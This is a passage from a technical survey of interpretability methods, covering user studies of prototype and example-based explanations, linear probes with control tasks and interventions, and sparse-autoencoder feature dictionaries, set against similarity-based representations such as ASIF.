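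In one task, people judged whether a prototype's highlighted patch showed a relevant part of the animal or car. They accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 95.2% of those from TesNet, the best method. In another task, they saw a prototype next to the region it had matched in a new picture and judged whether the two showed the same thing. They said yes for only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43.0% of those from TesNet, which was again the best method.

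In the prediction task, people saw a picture's ten most activated prototypes and the regions they matched, along with a class number and confidence level for each prototype. They then guessed which class the model had chosen. For ProtoPNet, they were right 96.0% of the time, even though people had judged the prototype and the region to be alike in fewer than half of its matches.

The class numbers probably explain most of this. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12 and have high confidence levels, the answer is almost certainly 12, and participants can give it without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues used numbers instead of species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about birds, but this also removed much of the reason to look at the pictures. The study had no group that saw the numbers without the pictures, so we don't know whether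 the pictures helped.

The task was also easier than predicting the model in general, because Davoodi and colleagues kept only pictures for which the top ten prototypes alone gave the same answer as the whole model. For ProtoPool, one of the successors, that holds for 12% of decisions on birds. Even among these, people predicted only 48.8% correctly, partly because each ProtoPool prototype counts towards several classes.

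A model can classify pictures well using similarities that people don't recognise, because a picture only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones. Davoodi and colleagues trained a version of TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each class of animal. It was about 88% accurate, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

The published traces in *ASIF* have the same weakness as the prediction task. Most stored captions in the arch trace mention a triumphal arch, so a reader could guess the winning label from the captions without knowing why the encoder represented the photographs as similar.

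### Finding where a concept applies

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, used a task in which the answer isn't written next to the pictures. Their system assigns each patch of an image to one of 1,024 learned concepts. They showed 120 people the patches that most strongly activate a concept and a new picture with four marked regions. Participants chose the region that matched the concept or answered "none of the above". Guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

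| Method | All pictures | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

PIP-Net is a later method related to ProtoPNet, CFM is a dictionary of concepts tied to language, and PartImageNet is a collection of varied photographs with labelled parts. All three methods did much better than guessing, so people can learn something about a coordinate from several patches that activate it. But the task only tests whether people can tell where a concept applies, not whether they can tell which property of that region the model responds to.

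Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently a concept's patches showed the same feature. These ratings didn't track their accuracy in the matching task. On birds, they rated DisParQ's concepts as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but were almost equally accurate with both. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, but were 16 points more accurate with DisParQ than with PIP-Net.

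The choice task in *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) is easier to pass without understanding the model. The method uses an image generator to create prototypes, so it needs no stored photographs. Participants saw one set of prototypes based on classes that the picture strongly activated and another based on random classes, and chose the set that matched the picture better. On ImageNet they were right 73% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for two earlier methods. But if the picture shows a tortoise and only one set contains shells, participants can choose correctly without knowing anything about the classifier. Each participant also judged only three ImageNet pictures, so the percentages may depend heavily on which pictures were used.

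### What ten clinicians wanted to know

SimplEx describes an input as a weighted mixture of stored examples. Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians its explanation for one patient, called Joe, after the network predicted that he would die of prostate cancer. The explanation described Joe as a mixture of 66% Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% Max, who had survived, with a score for how much each of their features mattered. The clinicians then rated how far they agreed with five statements, paraphrased here.

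| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of the two patients are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Giving both patients the same weight would lose valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients similar or different | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the patients used for comparison | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, the prediction for Joe would be more doubtful | 6 | 1 | 3 |

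The clinicians agreed most about the features, which is a difficulty for relative representations because a cosine doesn't show them. They were split on choosing their own comparison patients, which Crabbé and colleagues present as one of the method's advantages. With ten people and one case, these counts are imprecise. The clinicians also made no predictions, so we can't tell from the study whether the explanation made them better at judging the network.

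In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) report that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations. They also warn that such examples can mislead, because a person who sees two red, round objects may decide that the colour matters when the model is using the shape.

### Catching the model's mistakes

Examples that convince people in general may also convince them when the model is wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) tested this in two experiments with 349 people and a network that reads handwritten digits. Participants rated how correct the network's answers were, from 1 to 5. One group saw the three training images that best explained each answer, found with a nearest-neighbour search based on the features the network relied on. The other group saw three unrelated digits.

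| Answers rated | With similar examples | With unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, first experiment | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong answers, second experiment | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Right answers, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

Similar examples made wrong answers seem slightly more correct, but had no reliable effect on how correct right answers seemed. This doesn't necessarily mean that people misunderstood the network. If it classifies a 6 as a 0 and the nearest training images look like sixes but are labelled 0, the error is more excusable than it first seemed. And since everyone can read digits, people still rated the errors below 2 on average. Examples could do more harm where users can't check the answer, but the experiments didn't test this.

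The examples had no measurable effect on people's trust in the system as a whole. Trust depended on how many errors people saw, and it was highest among those who saw wrong answers only 3% or 4% of the time.

*HIVE* (2021) reports less reassuring results from studies of four methods with nearly 1,000 people. The methods included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and people couldn't use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. These results may differ from those of the digit experiments because few people can identify the 200 species of bird in the pictures.

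Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE relied on finely graded ratings, which people interpret differently, and hid the activation values that the model uses. HIVE also kept ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include part of the bird even when the prototype responds to the background. The display may therefore explain some of the misplaced trust. But ProtoPNet's own explanations use those rectangles, so its users would have the same problem.

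Similar examples can also help people with a task of their own. Ford and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people estimated the fat content of meals with the help of an AI system. They did better when the system explained its answers, for instance with photographs of four similar dishes. However, someone could get better at estimating fat without being able to predict the AI system's errors.

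### Which results apply to stored pairs

The studies differ in whether people saw whole examples and whether the model used those examples to reach its answer. ASIF's stored pairs are whole examples, and ASIF uses them to reach its answers.

| Study | What people saw | Did the model use it? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow and colleagues | Four whole photographs | No | Predicted the model |
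| Ford and colleagues | Three whole training images | Only in training | Rated the model's answers |
| Crabbé and colleagues | Two patients with weights | No, the mixture approximates the embedding | Gave opinions |
| Davoodi and colleagues (ProtoPNet) | Patches of training images | Yes | Judged similarity and predicted the model |
| Pardyl and colleagues | Patches that illustrate a concept | It used the concept, not the patches | Rated concepts and located them |
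| Borycki and colleagues | Generated images | No | Chose between explanations |

The baseball study is the closest to ASIF in its task and its use of whole photographs, but its classifier didn't use the neighbours to produce its answers. ASIF's stored pairs might help users more than the baseball neighbours did, because a user who treats them as votes would be roughly right. But ASIF uses 800 pairs, and people in these studies saw at most ten examples. Davoodi's study found low agreement about similarity, which may also be a problem for ASIF, but it tested patches from specially trained networks and didn't measure ASIF's similarities.

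No study in the table tested ASIF or LDIR, which describes texts by their similarity to anchor texts. Neither of the papers that introduced these methods includes a study with users.

### An experiment that would test the coordinates

A direct test would show people a new picture with two captions, the correct one and the wrong one that ASIF scores highest, and ask which ASIF will choose. Half the pictures should be ones that ASIF gets wrong, so that someone who always expects the correct caption would score 50%. Scoring higher would require knowing something about the model.

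The comparison groups matter more than the total score. Each would see the same pictures and captions, with different additional material:

- nothing else
- ten stored pairs chosen at random
- the ten nearest stored photographs
- the captions of those ten photographs, without the photographs
- the photographs and their captions together

If the captions alone helped users as much as the full pairs, the photographs would be unnecessary. No group should see the similarities for both the picture and the candidate captions, because participants could then work out the answer by arithmetic.

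Everyone would then predict ASIF's answers for new pictures without seeing any examples, which would test whether they had learned anything lasting. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls this task forward simulation and distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation, in which people predict how the answer changes when the input does. A useful variant for ASIF would change the collection instead of the input. In the earlier four-pair example, deleting the arch pair changes the answer from "triumphal arch" to "bus". A user who understands the trace should be able to predict this change.

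A separate task would test whether people know what one coordinate measures. Participants would see a stored photograph and two new pictures, and say which of the two the encoder rates as more similar to it. Each new picture should differ from the photograph in a single respect. If the photograph shows a stone arch, the choice might be between a steel arch and a stone wall. Another group would simply say which picture looks more similar to them. If both groups matched the encoder equally often, asking people to predict its ratings would have added nothing to their own sense of resemblance. The experiment could also measure whether, and by how much, participants' answers improve after they see ten other pictures with their similarities to the same photograph. The same design works for LDIR, with an anchor text and two new texts.

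Satellite images would test whether people can catch errors better than digits would, because most people can't label satellite images by eye and ASIF often gets them wrong. Participants would judge whether each answer is right, with and without seeing the stored pairs. They could also choose pairs to delete, and researchers could measure the edited model's accuracy on new images. This would test one of ASIF's main selling points with people other than its designers. Asking participants for their own labels before and after they see the pairs would show whether the examples distort their judgement, as examples did with baseball.

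Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. If the two baseball groups were about equal in size, the difference in the last block was roughly 0.9 standard deviations. A study would need about 80 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size. Language models would be cheaper participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation, so their scores might be poor evidence of whether the examples help a person.

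## Comparison with probing

A user who wonders whether the crowd contributes to the victory bus's coordinate of 0.8 has to start from the photograph and guess. In probing, a researcher instead starts with a property, such as the presence of a crowd, collects pictures with and without it, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to use their embeddings to tell the pictures apart. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews probing as a prominent way of analysing language networks, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it as one of the simplest and most widely used.

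### Training a linear probe

Suppose each training picture has an embedding $u_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the picture shows a crowd and −1 if it doesn't. The researcher keeps the encoder fixed and trains a probe by looking for a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $w \cdot u_i + b$ positive for pictures with crowds and negative for the others. The researcher then tests the probe on new labelled pictures. If half of them show crowds and the probe gets 95% right, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers is enough to detect crowds, at least in pictures like those in the test.

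*False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes that detect harmful requests from the internal vectors of Google's language model Gemma-3-4b-it. One probe scored 99.6% on requests from the dataset it was trained on and 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The probe may have learned surface patterns, such as particular words, instead of harmfulness.

A probe tests for a named property and needs examples labelled for it, so it can't find a property that nobody thought of. Each coordinate of a similarity-based representation instead comes with a stored photograph, which needs no such labels and can draw attention to something unexpected, as the picture of AC Milan's bus did in the published arch trace.

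### A probe is a weighted sum of similarities

Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train a probe, which is called regularisation. With squared errors, and leaving out $b$ for simplicity, training minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot u_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, so

$$-2\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot u_i)\,u_i + 2\lambda w = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \quad \alpha_i = \frac{y_i - w \cdot u_i}{\lambda}.$$

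The weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training embeddings, and the score of a new picture with embedding $u$ is

$$w \cdot u = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(u_i \cdot u).$$

Results of this kind are called representer theorems. If the embeddings have length 1, each $u_i \cdot u$ is a cosine similarity, so the probe's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates in a relative representation whose anchors are the probe's training examples. Other anchor weights can give the same scores, but this formula specifies one set.

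The stone arch $a = (0.8, 0.6)$ has the label 1 for "arch", and the bare rock $c = (0, 1)$ has the label −1. With $\lambda = 0.6$, their weights are exactly 1 and −1, so $w = a - c = (0.8, -0.4)$. We can check this because each weight equals the label minus the probe's score, divided by $\lambda$. The arch scores 0.4, which gives (1 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1, and the rock scores −0.4, which gives (−1 + 0.4) / 0.6 = −1.

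| New picture | Similarity to stone arch | Similarity to bare rock | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel arch | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Quarry face | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.16 |

The two pictures have the same coordinate for the stone arch, but the probe separates them because the quarry face also resembles the rock, and similarity to the rock counts against "arch". The labels, not the similarities alone, make the probe favour arches over stone. Different labels on the same photographs would give different weights and a probe for a different property.

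### Why a long sum is hard to read

The sum is a good explanation when there are only two examples. With a hundred copies of each photograph and the same $\lambda$, every weight shrinks to about 0.025 in magnitude, and the score becomes a sum of 200 small terms. Thousands of similar but distinct photographs have a similar effect. Squared error rarely gives an example a weight of exactly zero, so almost every example stays in the sum, whereas ASIF keeps only 800 coordinates. The largest weights can also mislead as a summary, because each weight is proportional to the remaining error on its example. A mislabelled picture may have a large weight, while a typical crowd that the probe fits perfectly has a weight near zero.

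Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, applied the theorem to whole image classifiers. Such a network usually ends in a linear layer on the embedding, which amounts to one probe per class. If training penalised that layer's weights and reached a point where the derivative is zero, each class's score splits exactly into contributions from the training images. For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the original outputs. Nolting and colleagues split their gorilla classifier in a similar way.

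Images that contribute positively are called excitatory, and those that contribute negatively are called inhibitory. ASIF has no direct equivalent of an inhibitory example, because a stored pair with positive similarities can only add to the sum of products. Such a pair can still lower a score through the rescaling.

Yeh and colleagues used inhibitory images to understand why their animal classifier mistook antelopes for deer. It got 15 of 181 antelope pictures wrong and called 12 of those deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. These images showed antelopes with other animals, such as an elephant, but were labeled only as the other animal. The network had apparently learned to lower the antelope score when a small antelope appears with something larger. This explains the low antelope score better than it explains why deer scored highest, but it does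 identify labels worth fixing.

The method is also faster than influence functions. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.1 seconds per test image after seven seconds of refitting, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method is fast because it uses only the last layer, whereas influence functions can take in the entire network. A representer point therefore doesn't show how the encoder came to place two images close together.

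Someone also can't keep a small subset of the terms and expect them to add up to the prediction. Crabbé and colleagues used the representer formula to try to rebuild a digit classifier's outputs from 1,000 randomly chosen training images. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average output. It was −7.2 for the digit classifier and about −66 million for the prostate cancer network, where they used 100 patients.

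They give two reasons: the theorem needs the whole training set, and it needs a point where the derivative is exactly zero, which deep networks rarely reach. The formula also divides by $\lambda$, which was 10,000 times smaller for the cancer network, so it would have magnified any departure from the theorem's conditions far more there. The test used random examples, so the examples with the largest contributions might still do better.

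### Control tasks

A high score may also reflect what the probe itself has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

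| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the same probe predicts meaningless tags almost as accurately. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

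*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model for the tags, scored 74.5% on random tags even though other tests suggested that the method itself learned little of the task. If the embedding already identifies the word, the probe has less to memorise, so a control score reflects both the embedding and the probe.

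Researchers still use such controls, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

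A single similarity coordinate can't learn a task in this way, because nobody trains it. The problem returns if someone trains a classifier on the coordinates, especially after sparsification. Sparsification gives nearly every picture its own pattern of nonzero entries, so the classifier could probably fit random labels for a very large collection of pictures.

People who name a coordinate can also read too much into it. The equivalent of a control task would be to show them ten photographs chosen at random and count how often they name a shared property just as confidently.

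### Information that is present but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that the embedding contains information, which the network may not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's vectors and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated the process with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

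| Property | Probe's accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, although six is a small number for a correlation. These results are for words that BERT could see in the input. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT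 seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries when predicting hidden words.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network trained to count black shapes. They copied the vector of a patch containing a shape from one picture into another with a different number of shapes. In the middle layers, this could change the network's count to that of the first picture, even though probes read the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes were more than 90% accurate but copying the vectors had no effect, so a researcher who relied on probes would have looked in the wrong layers.

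Part of the explanation lies in how the probe is trained. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, express the embeddings along uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on a direction is then

$$\frac{\text{covariance with the property}}{\text{variance along the direction} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and a second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction along which the embeddings hardly vary. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, they become about 0.24 and 0.01. The penalty that makes a probe a weighted sum of its examples also keeps it away from faint directions that happen to match the labels.

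Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, with probes that read a person's birth year from the vector for their name. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. The mean squared error was 13.7 with an unpenalised probe, the same as with no replacement. It was 7.1 with a penalised probe, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to shift the prediction this way. However, they chose the size of the penalty by its effect in this same test, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary penalised probe can be trusted without such a test.

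A direction can affect a model's behaviour without being the one where a property is easiest to read. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looked for the direction with the strongest effect on the behaviour of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. A probe restricted to that direction was 54% accurate at telling which of two tasks the model was doing, while probes restricted to random directions averaged 82.5%.

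The problem with random directions may also affect similarity coordinates, since each coordinate is the embedding's value along the direction of its anchor. If pictures with high similarity to the victory bus usually show crowds, a useful check is whether similarity to a random anchor predicts crowds just as well.

### What an intervention can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. They sort claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a probe can predict from a model's internal vectors whether the model will refuse a request, that is evidence that the vectors are associated with refusal. A claim that changing those vectors changes the refusal rate requires an experiment that changes them. It is harder still to show that a particular change would have made the model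 refuse one particular request, and an average over many requests doesn't establish this.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, judge an intervention by how completely it changes the target property and how well it leaves other properties alone. They tested six methods on BERT's representation of singular and plural and found a tradeoff between these two criteria. No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that switch a property to a different value did better than methods that erase it, such as the one used to produce the amnesic results.

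An intervention can also fail. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) pushed a language model's internal state in the direction its probe associated with a different answer. In a check planned beforehand, the answer changed in none of 400 cases, so the paper drew no causal conclusion either way.

A probe can have some effect on a model's behaviour even if it relies largely on features that have little influence on that behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Only 12 of the probe's 100 most heavily weighted features were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

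### Which similarities does the model use?

ASIF computes its score from the coordinates, so no intervention is needed to show that they affect it. A probe could help to test whether the crowd affects it too. If the probe supplies a direction $v$ of length 1 for crowds, moving the picture's embedding a distance $\delta$ along $v$ changes its dot product with an anchor $a$ by exactly $\delta\,(a \cdot v)$. Someone could then rescale the embedding, recompute the coordinates and see whether the chosen caption changes. The result would depend on how accurately the direction represents crowds, since it might also represent other properties that tend to occur with them.

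The case is weaker for similarities added to an already trained model, because the model doesn't use them to make its predictions. In the baseball study, for example, deleting a neighbouring photograph would have changed the explanation but not the classifier's label. Representer points come closer to being used, because the training images shaped the last layer's weights. But the trained network no longer uses the images themselves, so removing one has no effect until someone refits the layer.

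To test whether such a model uses what a coordinate measures, a researcher would have to change the embedding and run the rest of the network, which is hard to do for one anchor at a time. If we remove the steel arch's component along the stone arch $a$ and rescale the result to length 1, its similarity to $a$ falls from 0.8 to 0. But its similarity to $b$ also falls, from 0.6 to −0.28, and its similarity to the bare rock from 0 to −0.8. With 768 dimensions instead of two, similarities to unrelated anchors would change much less, but similarities to close neighbours such as $a$ and $b$ would still change together. The researcher might find that the model uses something those photographs share, without being able to attribute the effect to either one.

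## Comparison with learned feature dictionaries

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels or a property chosen in advance. Roberts and colleagues used one to find the stripes on a shirt. The autoencoder learns a set of directions, called features, such that every embedding is roughly a sum of a few of them. The set is called a dictionary, and such dictionaries have become a standard way to break a network's internal vectors into parts that people can read.

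### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

For an embedding $u$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(Eu + b), \qquad \hat u = \sum_j z_j\, d_j .$$

1. Multiply $u$ by a table of learned reading weights $E$ and add a learned constant $b$. This gives one number per feature.
2. Apply $\sigma$, which sets negative numbers and most of the small ones to zero. In the TopK version, only the $K$ largest survive. The surviving numbers $z_j$ are the features' activations.
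3. Multiply each feature's direction $d_j$ by its activation and add up the results to get $\hat u$, the rebuilt embedding.
4. During training, adjust $E$, $b$ and the directions so that $\hat u$ comes as close as possible to $u$ across many embeddings.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) represent each 768-number embedding using a dictionary of 4,096 features, of which 20 are active at a time. The cut-off works like ASIF's but leaves 20 entries to read instead of 800.

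Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE* that older techniques fit the same scheme with different restrictions. K-means clustering, for instance, allows exactly one active feature per input. Fel and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct embeddings more accurately than the older methods at the same level of sparsity.

### The quarry face described both ways

In the earlier two-number example, the first number of an embedding measures how arch-like a picture is, and the second measures how much stone it shows. The quarry face has the embedding (0.28, 0.96). Suppose one training run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1).

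| Description of the quarry face | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities to stored photographs | Stone arch: 0.80 | Bare rock: 0.96 |
| Features from the first run | "Arch": 0.28 | "Stone": 0.96 |
| Features from the second run | "Stone arch": 0.35 | "Stone": 0.75 |

The top row comes with two photographs, and the reader has to work out how the quarry face resembles them. The other rows start without names. Training returns only directions, so a person looks at the pictures that most activate the first direction, perhaps a steel arch, a footbridge and a rainbow, and labels it "arch". If that label is right, the reader knows what property is being measured, unlike with the photographs, and can see that the quarry face has very little of it.

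The "stone arch" feature has the same direction as the embedding of the stone arch photograph, but the feature's activation is 0.35 while the photograph's similarity is 0.80. An activation, like a weight in a SimplEx mixture, depends on the other terms in the sum, and here the "stone" feature already accounts for most of the stone.

Both dictionaries rebuild the quarry face perfectly with two active features. The second needs only one active feature for the stone arch, where the first needs two. But the second can't rebuild the steel arch, because that would take a negative amount of stone. If the training pictures include many stone arches and hardly any steel ones, a "stone arch" feature may mean fewer active features overall, and the user then never gets a feature for arches in general.

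### What a label can leave out

Researchers usually name a feature based on the inputs that activate it most, and they increasingly use a language model to do this. The name may not fit inputs that activate the feature more weakly.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a known failure called feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found that a feature for words that start with S stayed inactive on particular words that do start with S, and that this happened more in larger dictionaries. A user who trusts the feature's label would conclude that those words don't start with S.

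Zhang and colleagues study a related case, in which several concepts collapse into a broader one. Suppose a text mentions an apple and a pear. A dictionary with a feature for each fruit uses two active features and loses nothing. A dictionary with a single "fruit" feature uses one but loses whatever distinguishes the two. Let each active feature cost $\lambda$, and let each fruit differ from the shared fruit direction by an amount $\alpha$. The costs are $2\lambda$ for separate features and $\lambda + 2\alpha^2$ for the merged one. With $k$ fruits present, merging is at least as cheap when

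$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For two fruits with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. So a high $\lambda$, which favors shorter lists, can make each entry vaguer.

The formula compares only the two extreme dictionaries, but real ones can hold a "fruit" feature alongside features for single fruits. Zhang and colleagues still found the predicted ordering across families of related nouns in dictionaries for the small language model Pythia-160m. On families held out for the final test, the partial rank correlation between prediction and dictionary was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11 (negative is the predicted sign). But the evidence concerns whole families more than single features. Pushing the model along a family's shared direction had the same median effect on its output as pushing it along one member's direction.

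A label may also fit well without reflecting anything the network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that sparse autoencoders, probing and attribution can all produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against stated alternatives, much as control tasks do for probes.

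### Whether the same features come back

If a feature reflects something in the encoder, a second training run should find it again. To measure this, Fel and colleagues pair the features of the two runs' dictionaries one to one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible, and call this average the stability. In the toy example, the pairs have cosines of 0.8 and 1, so the stability is 0.9, even though one feature has changed from "arch" to "stone arch".

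Real dictionaries did much worse. When Fel and colleagues changed only the random seed, TopK autoencoders trained on the image network DINOv2 had a stability of 0.54. This average could mean that half of the concepts survive and half are replaced by unrelated ones, which is how they read it as a first approximation, or that every feature finds a partial match of 0.54. Their example seems to fit the second reading better, since the second most important feature for rabbits in one run had a best match of 0.58 in another.

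Results differ on which autoencoders are the most stable. In Fel's experiments, the version that penalises activation size had a stability score of 0.71, well above TopK. Brzozowski and Chung cite one earlier study with the same ranking and another in which TopK was more consistent. They suggest that comparisons depend on which sources of randomness researchers vary and which features they count.

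A relative representation doesn't have this problem, because its anchors are not learned. Anyone with the same encoder and stored photographs gets the same coordinates. This is a practical advantage, but it isn't evidence that the coordinates measure anything sensible.

### Features built from training examples

Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced to make dictionaries more stable, combine the two approaches. An ordinary autoencoder can place a feature's direction anywhere. An archetypal one has to build each direction as a mixture of reference points taken from the data:

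$$d_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, m_i + e_j, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1, \quad \|e_j\| \le \delta.$$

The $m_i$ are the reference points and the $w_{ji}$ are learned weights. Because the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, each mixture lies between the reference points. The strict version uses only these mixtures, with $\delta = 0$. The relaxed version adds a correction $e_j$ of limited length, because the reference points don't reach the outer edge of the data.

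In practice, this links each feature to training examples only indirectly, though in principle it would combine the strengths of both methods by giving each feature a list of examples. Fel and colleagues trained on more than 250 million patch embeddings from ImageNet. These were far too many to mix directly, so they used k-means to reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. Each centre is therefore an average of roughly 7,800 patches, and each feature may mix several centres. The learned anchors of Svendsen and colleagues have the same drawback.

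The restriction also applies only to the directions used for rebuilding, not to the reading weights $E$, which determine how active a feature is on a new picture. In the toy example, the "stone arch" direction is an exact copy of one stored example, so it satisfies the strictest archetypal rule. Its activation on the quarry face is still 0.35, while the similarity is 0.80. A user therefore can't read an archetypal feature's activation as a similarity to the examples in its mixture.

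The table shows results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 features. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its directions from data points.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on activations | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal version was as stable as the most stable method, and its accuracy was within a fraction of a point of TopK's. Its features also lay much closer to real data points, with a score of 0.06 compared with 0.55 for TopK (lower is better).

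Fel and colleagues ran two further tests that come closer to measuring whether the features are correct. In one, they took the weights that a trained classifier uses for each class and found the most similar feature. With 32,000 features on the image network ConvNeXt, the average similarity was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal version. The model demonstrably uses the directions given by these weights, so the gain matters, although 0.56 is far from a match. With only 512 features and the same $\delta$, the archetypal version did worse than TopK, at 0.12 against 0.17.

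The other test used collages of four objects from a known set and checked whether each object had a feature that signaled its presence. On DINOv2, TopK was right 81% of the time and the relaxed archetypal version 94%. TopK's 81% is less impressive than it looks because the sets held only 9 to 20 objects, so a feature that never responds would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

Some of the features would probably also be hard to find using a list of stored photographs. One responds to barbers but not to their customers, and another responds to the shadows of dogs.

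### The starting point and the metric

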